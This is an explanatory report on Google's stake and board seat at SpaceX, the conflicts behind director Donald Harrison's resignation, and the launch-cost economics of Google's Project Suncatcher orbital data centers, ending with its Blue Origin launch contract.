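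Other figures for Musk's voting power have been published. The ownership table in the prospectus counts 350 million Class B shares that Musk could get by exercising stock options, which puts him at 85.1% before the IPO and 84.4% after it. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, put it at 79%. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, gave 88.4% in a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Neither the 79% nor the 88.4% matches the prospectus, but Musk has firm control under any of these figures.

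### What Google can and cannot do with its shares

Both classes of shareholders vote together on most decisions, and Musk has enough votes to win alone. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Certain mergers and any change to Class B's rights also need their approval.

Class A shareholders have no separate votes of this kind, because SpaceX's charter opts out of the ones Texas law would otherwise require. Google's stake of about 7.4% of Class A therefore gives it no veto. Even if a vote excluded all of Musk's shares, Google would have only about 5% of the remaining votes.

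Google also cannot stop SpaceX from diluting its stake. The charter allows 36 billion Class A shares, almost five times as many as existed after the IPO, and existing shareholders have no right to buy new shares first to keep their percentage. The board can usually issue shares without a shareholder vote. Nasdaq requires one for certain issues of 20% or more, but Musk would decide that vote too.

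However, Google's stake is large enough for it to use some rights that most investors cannot. SpaceX's bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf, for example against directors who have mismanaged it, only if they hold at least 3% of the stock, alone or as a group. Google qualifies with 4.2%, as do funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, with 3.8%. Before the IPO, Tully wrote that probably only Musk would own enough. Any money won in such a suit would go to SpaceX, so Google would benefit only through its shares.

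Google can also put a proposal to a shareholder vote, but only if it asks Musk for support. SpaceX requires the proposer to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes, and everyone except Musk holds less than 18% combined. The proposer must also have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for at least six months, which Google can easily satisfy. Shareholders need 50% of the voting stock to call a special meeting, which Musk can do alone.

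Google's further rights under the 2020 investors' agreement concern selling shares. Starting six months after the IPO, the investors it covers can demand that SpaceX register their stock for public sale if the sale would raise more than $250 million. Holders of a majority of the covered shares must back the demand. Musk's entities hold some of those shares, so Google may not be able to make the demand alone. Google can also add its own shares when SpaceX registers other stock for sale.

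### Donald Harrison's board seat

A board seat can give an investor more influence than its votes do, because directors take part in major decisions and see plans that other shareholders don't. Donald Harrison joined SpaceX's board in February 2015, the month after Google invested. He was then Google's vice president of corporate development, the department that handles acquisitions and investments, and had previously been one of its senior lawyers. Since 2017 he has been president of global partnerships and corporate development.

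At the time of the IPO, Harrison was one of eight directors. Most of the others had long-standing ties to Musk's companies, according to Reuters' *Factbox-IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* (2026). SpaceX put Harrison in one of the five seats that only Class B holders fill, and Musk owned about 92% of Class B, so he could have removed Harrison at any time without giving a reason.

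Google may never have had a right to the seat. The summary of the 2020 investors' agreement in SpaceX's prospectus covers share registration and mentions no right to name a director. Only Class B holders or the remaining Class B directors can fill the vacancy Harrison left, so Google has no formal way to put another executive there.

Harrison also could not act just as Google's delegate, because a director owes loyalty to the company whose board they sit on, even if a shareholder pays their salary. SpaceX's charter shields directors from damages for many kinds of mistake, but not for breaching that duty. For example, Harrison could have faced a lawsuit for voting for an underpriced launch contract because it suited Google.

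### How SpaceX handled his conflicts of interest

SpaceX's board classed Harrison as independent, along with Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. Under Nasdaq's rules, an independent director has no relationship with the company that would interfere with their judgment. The board considered how much SpaceX stock each director and their affiliates owned, and that Harrison's employer did business with SpaceX. It found that payments from that business in each of the last three fiscal years had not exceeded $200,000 or 5% of either company's revenue, whichever was greater.

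Based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the 5% limit is $934 million, which the chip-rental contract would soon exceed. At $920 million a month, a full year of rent is about $11 billion, or 59% of that revenue. Nasdaq's payment test also covers the current year, but it disqualifies a director only if they are an executive officer, partner or controlling shareholder of the other company. It is unclear from the prospectus whether Harrison was an executive officer of Google in this sense. If he was, he would have lost his independent status once the payments passed the limit.

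Whether a director counts as independent depends mainly on their ties to SpaceX. Someone who works for a competitor can therefore count as independent and still have a conflict of interest whenever the board discusses that competitor.

SpaceX planned to adopt a policy on deals with insiders when it went public. According to SpaceX's summary, the audit committee would review transactions of more than $120,000 in which directors, executives, holders of more than 5% of any class of stock, or their close relatives have a material interest. A committee member with an interest in the deal could not discuss or vote on it. Harrison was not due to sit on the audit committee, and the summary contains no similar rule for the full board. The Council of Institutional Investors says any director with a conflict should disclose it and abstain, and it urged SpaceX to adopt stronger procedures.

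This policy could still apply to Google even though Harrison has left. Google holds 7.4% of Class A shares, above the 5% threshold, so a large launch contract would need the audit committee's approval. But SpaceX may not treat Google as covered, since it left Google out of its table of holders above 5%.

The charter is more permissive about business opportunities. Normally, a director who finds a deal that would suit the company may have to offer it to the company first. SpaceX waives that right unless someone brings the deal to the director "expressly and solely" in their role at SpaceX. If a satellite-parts maker had approached Harrison at Google about a sale, he could have pursued it for Google without telling SpaceX.

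Ervine notes that both Texas and Delaware allow such clauses. An executive whose job is finding deals for Google could hardly have served on the board without one. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to reconsider how broad the clause was, but it covers only business opportunities and does not allow a director to pass SpaceX's confidential plans to an employer.

### The US rule against shared directors

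Separately, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Companies count as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. The government does not have to show that the shared director did any harm. The usual remedy is for the person to give up one of the posts.

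The rule applies only if each company has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold that regulators adjust every year, currently a little over $50 million. Even above that threshold, two companies may share a director if competing sales are below roughly $5 million or below 2% of total sales at either company, or below 4% of total sales at both.

Google and SpaceX easily pass the size threshold, and they have competed in AI since the xAI merger. SpaceX's AI business, which includes advertising on X, brought in 17% of its revenue in 2025. Not all of that competes with Google, but the part that does could well exceed 2% of SpaceX's sales. Sales of Gemini alone might fall below 2% of Google's revenue, but if X's advertising business counts as a competitor to Google's, Google's competing sales are far above 2%, because it earns most of its money from ads.

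It is less certain that Harrison held a Google post that the rule covers. SpaceX's prospectus does not list him as a director of Alphabet, so section 8 would have to cover him as an officer. The statute covers only officers whom a board elects or chooses, and his title of president does not show whether one did. Antitrust agencies have also argued that a company can itself be the "person" serving on a board when it sends an employee there. That theory would fit Harrison better if Google had a right to choose him for SpaceX's board, but the prospectus does not show that it did.

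Even if the rule applied, Harrison may have left in time. A director who was eligible when elected has a year to step down after a change in the company's business makes them ineligible. If the xAI merger on February 2, 2026 was that change, the year would have ended in February 2027, three months after he resigned. The deadline could have come sooner if joining the post-IPO board counted as a new election.

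In 2009, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Google and Apple for sharing two directors. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board that August, and Arthur Levinson left Google's board in October. Section 8 could plausibly have applied to Harrison too, but that is an interpretation of the statute, and no court or agency is on record as finding a violation.

### Why Harrison resigned

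Harrison told SpaceX on November 4, 2026 that he was leaving its board, and the company disclosed it two days later. SpaceX said he had not resigned over any disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026). Musk thanked him on X the same day and said Harrison's job at Alphabet created too many conflicts of interest with his board work, according to IT之家's *谷歌高管哈里森辞去 SpaceX董事会职务* (2026). Neither article mentions section 8 or an antitrust investigation.

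Both explanations can be true. US-listed companies must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement, so such statements are routine. SpaceX's statement is evidence against an open dispute, but a director can have serious conflicts of interest without disagreeing with anyone.

Musk's explanation is easy to believe. By November, Google competed with SpaceX in AI, had a contract to rent its chips and was one of its largest shareholders, and Harrison ran Google's partnerships. But those conflicts had existed for months, so they don't explain why he left when he did.

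A possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's electric car company, may help explain the timing of Harrison's departure from SpaceX's board. In October, Musk disclosed that both companies had formed committees of independent directors to consider a merger. 金融界's *谷歌企业发展总裁哈里森卸任SpaceX董事，SpaceX独立董事小组正评估与特斯拉合并可能性* (2026) reports that Harrison was on SpaceX's committee. The article is weak evidence, because it carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, and Free Press Journal reported that Musk had not publicly named the members. Harrison's membership is still plausible, since he was one of only six independent directors.

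The merger would have given Harrison another conflict of interest. Alphabet owns Waymo, whose driverless taxis compete with Tesla's, so he would have helped decide whether SpaceX should buy or join a competitor of his employer. He would probably also have seen confidential information about Tesla's plans.

Google's choice of Blue Origin for its first heavy-lift launch may also have been a factor. Google announced it on November 19, two weeks after Harrison resigned. If he knew about the decision beforehand, he was on SpaceX's board while his employer prepared to hire a SpaceX competitor. This is only an inference from the dates and his job, and neither SpaceX nor Musk gave it as a reason.

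Harrison's departure may matter to SpaceX's other shareholders if the Tesla merger goes ahead. Of the five remaining independent directors, Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board, and Jurvetson did until 2020. Harrison had conflicts of interest too, but his employer's tens of billions of dollars in SpaceX stock gave it good reason to oppose overpaying for Tesla.

Tesla and SpaceX had not settled the terms of a deal as of December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to approve any deal. Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to approve it without Google. If SpaceX paid with new shares, as it mostly did for xAI, Google's percentage stake in SpaceX would fall again.

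## What does Google's orbital project need from a rocket company?

Google needs launches to cost about $200 per kilogram, less than a tenth of what they cost on a Falcon 9, and it would need hundreds of them for a full-size data center. It needs much less for now, because its prototype is the size of a refrigerator and launched alongside other customers' satellites.

The $200 figure comes from *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the technical paper Google published when it announced Project Suncatcher. In it, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) propose a data center made of many small satellites. They rejected a single large station because humans or robots would have to assemble it in space.

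### How the satellites would work together

The satellites would fly about 650 km up in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night around the Earth. They would get near-constant sunlight, so they wouldn't need heavy batteries, but signals would take longer to reach some places on the ground.

Large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Google wants about 10 terabits per second, at least 100 times as much. It plans to reach that rate by flying the satellites close together. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a telescope 10 cm wide catches at most 1.6 microwatts from 5,000 km away. Fast transceivers used in data centers on the ground need about 240 microwatts to receive 24 colors of light at once, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. Halving the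 distance quadruples the light received, and at about 300 km the telescope receives enough. At shorter distances, several beams also fit side by side, with four at 1.25 km and 16 at 320 m.

The paper's example is a cluster of 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 m apart. Each satellite follows its own natural orbit. All the orbits take the same time, so the group stays together without constant use of thrusters, though its shape changes as it goes around. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly distorts the pattern. The researchers calculate that slightly changing the cluster's shape would limit the necessary correction to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center, which is modest.

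Nobody has flown so many satellites so close together. This result comes from a simplified simulation of gravity that leaves out air drag, which can push neighboring satellites by different amounts.

In a laboratory bench test of the optical link, Google used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second each way through open air. The total, 1.6 terabits per second, is at most 16% of the target. The test did not involve two moving satellites, which would have to keep each laser on target to within about 5 millimeters at a distance of 5 km. Commercial satellite links already point that accurately.

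These fast links set Suncatcher apart from most other plans for data centers in space, according to Сизов (2026), in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*. They would let many satellites work on one large job. Because of the links, the rocket company would have to place dozens of satellites in nearly the same orbit.

### Radiation and heat

Radiation can ruin a chip over the years by building up charge in its insulating layers, and a single particle can flip a bit and corrupt a calculation. To measure both effects, Google ran memory tests and an AI model on a Trillium TPU and its server while exposing them to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis.

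Google expects a chip in this orbit to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. That assumes shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, which would weigh 27 kg per square meter. The TPU's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, which one chip received.

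The chips should therefore survive, but they will make mistakes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found about one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, for every 17 rad. That is about nine per chip per year, or one in roughly 3 million answers if the chip produces one answer a second. This rate is probably acceptable for a chatbot. Errors matter more in training, because they can carry over into the model. A training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten silent errors an hour at that rate, and the researchers write that the effect needs more study. The beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include some heavier particles.

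The paper covers heat in much less detail. Heat pipes would carry it from the chips to radiators, preferably without pumps or other moving parts that could fail. In a vacuum, the radiators can lose heat only by emitting infrared light. A surface at 50°C gives off at most about 620 watts per square meter, so a satellite using 28 kilowatts would need at least 45 square meters of radiating surface. It would need more in practice because the sun and the Earth also warm the radiators. Travis Beals, who leads the project, told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the prototype. Better cooling would therefore reduce the cost of launch.

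### The price at which orbit could compete

In its cost argument, Google compares launching a solar-powered satellite with buying electricity for a data center on Earth. Sunlight is free, but Google has to pay to launch the satellite and replace it when it wears out.

The researchers' best example is SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg. SpaceX has not published the satellite's power output, so they estimate 28 kilowatts from the apparent size of its solar panels. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost $115,000, or about $4,100 per kilowatt. Over a five-year life, that is about $820 per kilowatt per year (the paper has $810 because of rounding). US data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 for the same amount of power, depending on local electricity prices and how much power goes to cooling and other overhead.

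The table shows the same calculation at other launch prices. *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) gives the $2,700 figure for the Falcon 9.

| Launch price per kilogram | Basis | Launch cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | Falcon 9, in Google's paper | $14,800 |
| $2,700 | Falcon 9, according to Galinger | $11,100 |
| $1,800 | Falcon Heavy, in Google's paper | $7,400 |
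| $1,000 | Low end in 2026, according to Michigan Public | $4,100 |
| $200 | Google's target | $820 |

Current launch prices are all too high to compete with even the most expensive power on the ground, which would require launches at about $730 per kilogram. Matching the cheapest would require about $140. The $200 target is therefore a round number within a wide range, and the researchers note that SpaceX and others often cite it too.

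The satellite's weight matters as much as the launch price. A OneWeb internet satellite weighs 150 kg and generates only 0.8 kilowatts, so even at $200 per kilogram its launch would cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year. Suncatcher satellites would have to weigh about as little per kilowatt as Starlink's, even though they would carry TPUs and large radiators. If they weighed twice as much, Google would need a price of $100 per kilogram to keep the launch cost per kilowatt the same.

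The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellite. The price of electricity on Earth helps pay for the power plant, but Google's figure for orbit doesn't include solar panels. Each $1 million spent on building a 28-kilowatt satellite would add about $7,100 per kilowatt per year, far more than the launch cost. Google's figure for Earth leaves out the building and its cooling equipment, so a full comparison would raise both figures. The researchers write that their comparison is not a full economic analysis. It suggests that launch costs need not be the obstacle, but it does not show that computing in orbit would be as cheap as on Earth.

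### Why the estimate depends on Starship

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram around 2035. One of their two methods uses a learning curve, in which SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. They start with the Falcon Heavy, which cost about $1,800 per kilogram when SpaceX had launched some 400 tons in total. At that rate, reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 tons. If each Starship carries 200 tons, that is about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years.

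The figure of 1,800 flights is a rough estimate, although Rahmoune (2026), in *Data centers dans l'espace*, presented it as a condition that Starship must meet before Google's project becomes viable. The researchers found learning rates of 18% to 24%, depending on the data they used. From their starting point, a rate of 24% would require only about 500 flights, while 18% would require 4,300. Starship's current design capacity of 100 tons would double all of these numbers.

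SpaceX's recent prices are a reason for caution. The company had launched about 7,400 tons by March 2026, and at that total the curve predicts a price of roughly $700 per kilogram, which is lower than any price in the table. SpaceX's costs may have fallen further than its prices, since it has had little competition and could keep the savings as profit, but Google would still have to pay the higher prices.

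The other method is to estimate what a Starship flight would cost SpaceX, based on a planned version that lifts 200 tons. Without reuse, the cost is about $460 per kilogram, so SpaceX would lose money charging $200. The cost falls to $60 or less if SpaceX uses each part ten times, and to about $15 with 100 uses. Fuel alone costs about $8. If SpaceX kept a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate that the researchers cite, customers would pay about $240 with ten uses, still above $200. A $200 price therefore depends on SpaceX reusing the whole rocket many times and passing on much of the saving.

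Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 Starlink satellites. Two weeks later, Galinger still treated frequent flights and reuse as goals SpaceX had yet to reach. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the Falcon 9 is unlikely to reach $200, partly because it has too little room for cargo.

Blue Origin's New Glenn is another large rocket with a reusable booster. It first reached orbit in January 2025 and first landed its booster that November. The researchers based their price estimates only on SpaceX, but they expect competition from Blue Origin and others to push prices down. A second supplier could therefore be useful to Google even if its rocket never became the cheapest.

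The cluster of 81 satellites would weigh about 47 tons if each one weighed as much as a Starlink v2 mini. That is twice what a Falcon 9 can lift, but less than half of a Starship load. But it would generate only 2.3 megawatts. A gigawatt, roughly what SpaceX's two Colossus complexes use, would take about 36,000 satellites weighing 20,500 tons in total. That is almost three times the mass SpaceX had launched by March 2026, and it would take 205 Starship flights at 100 tons each. Launching it would cost $4 billion at $200 per kilogram or $55 billion at $2,700, and Google would have to repeat the launches every five years.

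### The main objections

The strongest outside criticism is that launch isn't the only thing that costs more in space. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said in NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) that much of the technology already works at a research level. But he also said that removing heat and repairing hardware are difficult, and that cost and complexity could grow by a factor of 10 or even 100, "so there has to be a big payoff."

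Google's researchers concede much of this. Their simplest solution to the repair problem is to launch spare chips, but spares add weight, and the worked example does not include them.

The link to the ground is another weak point. Radio is enough for a pilot project, but a large system would need lasers that work through a turbulent atmosphere. The researchers cite a record of 200 gigabits per second, which NASA set in 2023. That is 2% of what Google wants between two satellites. Answers to text questions need little data, so a slow ground link would limit some uses far more than others.

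Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* independently analyzes the economics. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter gives the paper's break-even launch price as around $100 per kilogram, half of Google's, and considers even that too optimistic for the next few years. A lower threshold than Google's is plausible once the cost of the satellite is included.

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said that computing in orbit could be up to 100 times as expensive as on the ground, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. She added, "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." At a launch price of $2,700 per kilogram, putting the example satellite in orbit costs between 4 and 19 times as much as power on the ground, so most of a 100-fold difference would have to come from the hardware, its upkeep or a much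 heavier satellite.

Beals mostly answers such criticism by asking for time. When Google announced the project, it said the idea was "not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as quoted in Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). In October 2026, Beals told NPR that orbit would not be cheaper within the next five years and that a working system is of little help "if it's always going to be too expensive to be practical". His timeline is consistent with the paper's estimate of about 2035.

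Lighter satellites could offset some of the cost if launch prices fall more slowly. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite made of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator. Copper wires, rather than lasers, would carry 800 gigabits per second between chips half a meter apart. Google's researchers also expect to combine these parts eventually, but their current plan keeps them separate.

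### What the prototype has shown

Google's prototype has shown that a TPU can survive a launch and run an AI model in orbit. According to Rojas, the satellite as a whole experiences up to 10 times the force of gravity during launch, and individual parts experience 50 to 100 times. Before launch, Google shook it along all three axes and tested it in a vacuum chamber. Checking the satellite's systems after launch took about three weeks.

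In the last week of October, Google sent the satellite a request as it passed over a ground station. Gemma 4, an open Google model already on board, wrote a haiku about being in space, and the satellite sent it back while flying over Svalbard, Norway. The team then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's own systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*.

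In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), Beals called the satellite's reply the first AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit. The startup Starcloud had already launched another powerful AI chip, the Nvidia H100, which is common in data centers, in November 2025 and used it to run a Google model.

The satellite generates up to 1 kilowatt and can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes. Stanciuc attributes this to the limited power, while NPR reported before the first run that heat would limit sessions to 15 minutes. Power and heat may both be limits, since every watt a chip uses turns into heat. The cost argument depends on continuous operation, which the prototype is far from achieving.

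Google had not yet tested how the chips cope with heat and radiation in orbit when Stanciuc wrote on November 1. A few short answers could not settle the radiation question, because the proton tests suggest that a chip makes a silent error only about once every six weeks. Google hopes to operate the satellite for a year, which should be long enough to compare the error rate in orbit with the rate in the proton tests.

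If the chips hold up, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027. They will generate more power than the single prototype and test whether a laser link between them works outside the laboratory. Google originally planned to start with this pair, by early 2027, and to use it to share AI work between satellites. Two satellites cannot show whether dozens can fly 100 to 200 m apart without colliding.

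## What was discussed in May 2026, and what came of it?

In May 2026, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Google and SpaceX were discussing a deal for rocket launches. Six months later, Google gave its first heavy-lift launch to Blue Origin. SpaceX has carried one small prototype into orbit for the project, but it had no publicly known larger launch contract by early December.

### What the Wall Street Journal reported

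On May 12, the Journal reported that Google was in talks with SpaceX for a rocket-launch deal while expanding its own plans for orbital data centers, citing "people familiar with the discussions". One of these people said Google was also discussing a possible deal with other launch companies. The story, as republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, does not name those companies.

The story gives no price, rocket, number of flights or launch dates. It also leaves open how far along the talks were, and whether the rockets would carry more prototypes or the first part of a working data center. A launch deal could therefore have meant a single Falcon 9 flight for less than $100 million, or the roughly 200 Starship flights needed for a gigawatt of computing.

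The Journal had reported only talks about launches, but some later coverage made the talks sound more ambitious. *Google is also apparently interested in SpaceX data centers in space* (heise online, 2026) says the companies were discussing an agreement to bring data centers into orbit. Under an ordinary launch contract, Google would keep its own satellites and chips, and SpaceX would only transport them. The heise article also describes the cluster of 81 satellites as Google's first planned constellation, but Google's paper uses it only as a worked example.

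The week before, Anthropic had said it was interested in developing orbital data centers with SpaceX, as part of an agreement to use SpaceX's chips on the ground. Nothing in the Journal's story suggests that Google wanted to develop its orbital data centers jointly with SpaceX.

### How reliable the report is

The other coverage of the talks relies on the Journal. Babu's Reuters article from the same day repeated the Journal's main points and added that neither SpaceX nor Google had immediately responded to requests for comment. The heise online article has no sources of its own for the talks either, so the additional coverage doesn't make the news more certain.

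Some websites wrote that Google had confirmed the talks, but no Google statement confirming or denying them has come to light. That means little, because companies often refuse to discuss ongoing negotiations.

Even so, the report is probably accurate. More than one person described the talks, and Google had an obvious reason to hold them. The Journal noted that SpaceX is the leading commercial launch provider, so anyone planning a large satellite project would probably ask it for an offer. The later contract with Blue Origin also fits the claim that Google was talking to other launch companies, although the talks with Blue Origin could have started after May.

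But if talks with SpaceX were to be expected, they are weak evidence of what Google intended. Large customers usually ask several suppliers for offers before they buy. The report doesn't show that Google preferred SpaceX or was close to signing anything.

The motives of the Journal's sources are unknown. News of Google as a possible customer could help SpaceX sell its shares, while news of talks with other launch companies could help Google bargain for a lower price. The story contains both, so it does not read like a leak that served only one side.

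### The weeks before the IPO

The story appeared exactly one month before SpaceX's shares began trading. The Journal wrote that orbital data centers were central to SpaceX's pitch to investors. Earlier in the year, SpaceX had applied to a federal regulator to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose, about 100 times as many as Starlink had at the end of March.

Investors had reason to wonder whether anyone else wanted computing in orbit. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the idea ridiculous, at least under current conditions, according to heise online. He pointed to launch costs and the difficulty of repairing failed chips. The market research company Gartner was equally dismissive and recommended building more data centers on Earth. Altman was not neutral, since OpenAI competes with both Google and SpaceX, but Google's own researchers acknowledge the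 problems he raised.

A launch contract with Google would have helped answer such doubts by showing that a company with long experience running data centers was willing to pay for large launches. Babu also noted that a Google deal would be the second time Musk had made peace with an AI rival he had publicly criticized, after the Anthropic agreement.

The deal with Google that SpaceX did disclose before the IPO was the chip-rental contract, which concerns data centers on the ground.

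### The October prototype flight

Google's prototype went up on Transporter-18, one of SpaceX's regular rideshare missions. SpaceX had scheduled the Falcon 9 launch for October 1 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, according to *Start von SpaceX Falcon9 mit Transporter-18 Mission* (2026). Google had announced its plan for prototypes in November 2025, so the launch did not necessarily result from the talks, even though it came less than five months after the Journal's story.

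Google's partner for the prototypes is Planet Labs, which operates a large fleet of satellites that photograph the Earth. Planet said in *Planet to Build and Operate Advanced Space Platform for Google’s Project Suncatcher* that it would "deploy two prototype satellites for Google". Google pays for this under a research and development contract, according to de Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*. The prototypes are based on Owl, Planet's new imaging satellite, but have larger solar panels.

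Neither Google nor Planet appears to have said who booked the place on Transporter-18. Planet is the more likely buyer, because it had agreed to deploy the satellites and was already a regular SpaceX customer. It flew with SpaceX for the eighth time in January 2023 (Planet Labs' *36 Planet SuperDoves Successfully Launch on SpaceX’s Falcon 9 Rocket*). Planet launched another 38 satellites on Transporter-15 in November 2025, a few weeks after Google announced Project Suncatcher (Planet Labs' *Planet Launches High-Resolution Pelican-5, Pelican-6 Satellites and 36 SuperDoves* (2025)).

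Planet also had 19 satellites of its own on Transporter-18. They had arrived at the launch site by August 31, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Ships Tanager-2 and 18 SuperDoves to Launch Site* (2026). That announcement doesn't mention Google's prototype, so it doesn't show whether Planet or Google booked the prototype's place on the launch.

The date of the booking is also unknown. The original plan was to launch two prototypes together, so Google and Planet must have decided later to send one ahead. They could have made that decision before or after May. Either way, they would hardly have needed a special deal, because SpaceX sells rideshare places to anyone at listed prices.

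The October flight is therefore weak evidence that the talks led to anything, but it does show that SpaceX was still willing to launch Google's AI chips eight months after buying xAI.

### The Blue Origin contract

On November 19, Blue Origin and Google announced that a New Glenn rocket would launch satellites for Project Suncatcher in the first quarter of 2029. Blue Origin describes the deal as a launch services agreement, which is a firmer commitment than talks. *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) calls the flight the project's first heavy-lift launch. The flight is dedicated to Suncatcher, so Google can choose the orbit and doesn't have to fit its satellites around other customers' cargo.

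Reuters reported that the rocket will carry several satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as a rack of servers in a data center. Blue Origin did not disclose the exact number of satellites or the price, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).

An ordinary rack uses around 10 kilowatts, and the densest AI racks use more than 100. Even if each new satellite matched only one rack, it would therefore need at least 10 times as much power as the 1-kilowatt prototype, and perhaps more than 100 times.

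EconoTimes points out that Blue Origin did not explain how the 2029 flight relates to the earlier plan for two prototypes. The flight is most likely the next stage after them. If the pair now planned for 2027 works, it would make sense to try several larger satellites at once. The flight would still be an experiment, because even ten satellites of 100 kilowatts each would provide one megawatt, a thousandth of what SpaceX's Colossus complexes use.

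### Why Google may have chosen New Glenn

The news coverage doesn't say why Google chose New Glenn over a SpaceX rocket. Beals called the dedicated launch a milestone for the project, according to EconoTimes, and Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn business at Blue Origin, spoke of studying computing in space and its potential to expand the space economy. Neither remark explains the choice, so possible reasons have to be inferred by comparing the rockets and the two companies.

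| Rocket | Maximum load to low orbit | Width of the cargo section | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | 23 tons | 5.2 m | Flies routinely |
| Falcon Heavy | 64 tons | 5.2 m | Flies occasionally |
| New Glenn | 45 tons | 7 m | Apparently not flown since a May explosion |
| Starship | 100 tons (planned) | 9 m | First reached orbit in September |

Google may need New Glenn's width more than its lifting power. A 100-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 2 tons if it produced as much power per kilogram as a Starlink v2 mini. Five would weigh 10 tons, or 20 tons if Google's design were twice as heavy. New Glenn could easily lift either load, and a Falcon 9 might just manage the heavier one without recovering its booster. But each satellite would need large solar panels and radiators, which take up a lot of room even when folded. New Glenn's cargo section has about 80%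 more floor area than a Falcon's, and Google's researchers had already named lack of room as a weakness of the Falcon 9. If Google needed the extra width, Starship was the only SpaceX rocket that could provide it.

Price probably did not decide the matter. Wikipedia's *New Glenn* article puts the cost at $68 million to $110 million per launch. With a full load, that is about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram, which is similar to SpaceX's Falcon rockets and many times Google's long-term target of $200. But even $110 million is a small amount for Alphabet, which spent that much on data centers and other equipment roughly every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. A low price would matter more if the contract also gave Google rights to later flights, but there is no public sign that it does.

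New Glenn's recent record is an argument against choosing it. On April 19, 2026, the rocket had a problem deploying its satellite (Pashankar and Ludlow, 2026, *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*). In late May, about two weeks after the Journal reported Google's talks, an explosion wrecked the rocket's launchpad during a hot-fire test, in which the engines run while the rocket stays on the ground.

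GeekWire reported that Blue Origin decided not to rebuild the pad as it had been and to change how it prepares rockets for launch. At that point it still planned to fly again in 2026. On December 4, Blue Origin announced that a New Glenn second stage had passed a hot-fire test at a NASA site in Mississippi.

These problems matter less for a launch in 2029 than for one in 2027, because Blue Origin has more than two years to repair the damage and fly other missions first. Starship, the alternative, was also a risky choice, since it had first reached orbit less than two months before Google announced the contract.

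Other customers ordered New Glenn launches after the explosion. The satellite company EnduroSat booked two dedicated flights on November 25, according to Blue Origin. On December 3, Amazon ordered 120 more launches for its satellite internet service, Amazon Leo (Wall, 2026, *Rocket megadeal*). Amazon's order is weaker evidence of the rocket's quality, because Jeff Bezos founded both Amazon and Blue Origin. The Amazon launches are due to start in 2029, so if New Glenn returns to service late, Google's flight may have to compete with them for rockets and launch dates.

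The most convincing reason for the choice is that Google wanted a second supplier. A customer that depends on SpaceX alone has little bargaining power, and an order for Blue Origin helps a little to preserve the competition that Google's researchers expect to lower prices. This would also explain why Google talked to several launch companies in the spring. This is an inference, because neither company is known to have said so.

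If Google also wanted to avoid paying a competitor, it succeeded only in part. Blue Origin and Amazon are separate companies, but Bezos has interests in both, and Amazon's cloud business, the world's largest, competes directly with Google's. This gives Google some of the same concerns it has about Musk and SpaceX.

### Is a larger SpaceX contract still possible?

No larger SpaceX launch contract for Project Suncatcher was publicly known in early December 2026. Reuters' article on the Blue Origin deal mentions the SpaceX launch of Google's October prototype but no further order.

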